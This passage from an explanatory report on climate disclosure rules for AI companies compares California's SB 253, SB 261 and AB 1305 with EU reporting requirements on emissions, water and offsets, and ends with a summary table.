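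Europe's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive could fill some of these gaps. By 2029 it would require OpenAI and Anthropic to report all their emissions, including Scope 3, according to Raimonde and Maxwell. Its reporting standards also cover carbon credits and, where a company judges the subject important to its business, water. But the EU has already narrowed and postponed the directive under pressure from the Trump administration, so companies may avoid some of these requirements.

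### Cost, accuracy and pressure

Business groups object to both the cost of broad reporting and compelled speech. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes Decision to Pause California Climate Disclosure Law* (2025) warns of "massive compliance costs for companies and their supply chains" and argues that one state should not be able to impose them. California's own chamber, CalChamber (2025), objected that SB 261 would have forced companies into speech that they could not undo. The cost argument is strongest for small suppliers, which fall below SB 253's revenue threshold but would still have to answer their customers' questions about emissions. It is weaker for the largest AI companies, since Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia already calculate Scope 3 emissions.

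Mary Nichols, a former head of CARB, told Marketplace that she hopes publishing the data will pressure companies to clean up. The studies that the Ninth Circuit credited offer some support for this for Scopes 1 and 2. Evidence for Scope 3 is missing, partly because few governments have required those reports for long. Ceres, the investor network behind the study of power-plant water, reaffirmed its support for both California laws after the ruling. Customers also have an interest in disclosure. Sasha Luccioni told Raimonde and Maxwell that businesses wanting to choose AI services with sustainability in mind are "flying blind".

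Masanet told Marketplace that technology companies would rather count the emissions that AI might save elsewhere in the economy. Those savings may be real, but like avoidance credits, they depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. They are therefore less certain than the Scope 3 figures that the court considered too inaccurate to require.

Neither California nor the EU requires companies to report a separate figure for experiments. California's SB 253 requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol, so they cannot subtract offset credits from the emissions they report. Another California law, AB 1305, requires companies that buy offsets and advertise themselves in the state as carbon neutral or net zero to identify the projects behind the credits.

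| Rule | Water | Embodied carbon | Experiments | Offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 (in force) | No | No | Only within the company total, and possibly not if computing is rented | No |
| SB 253, Scope 3 (blocked) | No | Within the supply-chain total | Would add rented computing, without a separate figure | No |
| California's AB 1305 | No | No | No | Yes, for companies that make such claims |
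| EU data centre reporting | Yes, but the public sees only averages and totals | No | Only within a site's total energy | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Unclear, and only regulators see the energy figure | No |
| EU company reporting (by 2029) | Company figures, if the company judges water important enough | Within the supply-chain total | Only within the company total | Yes |
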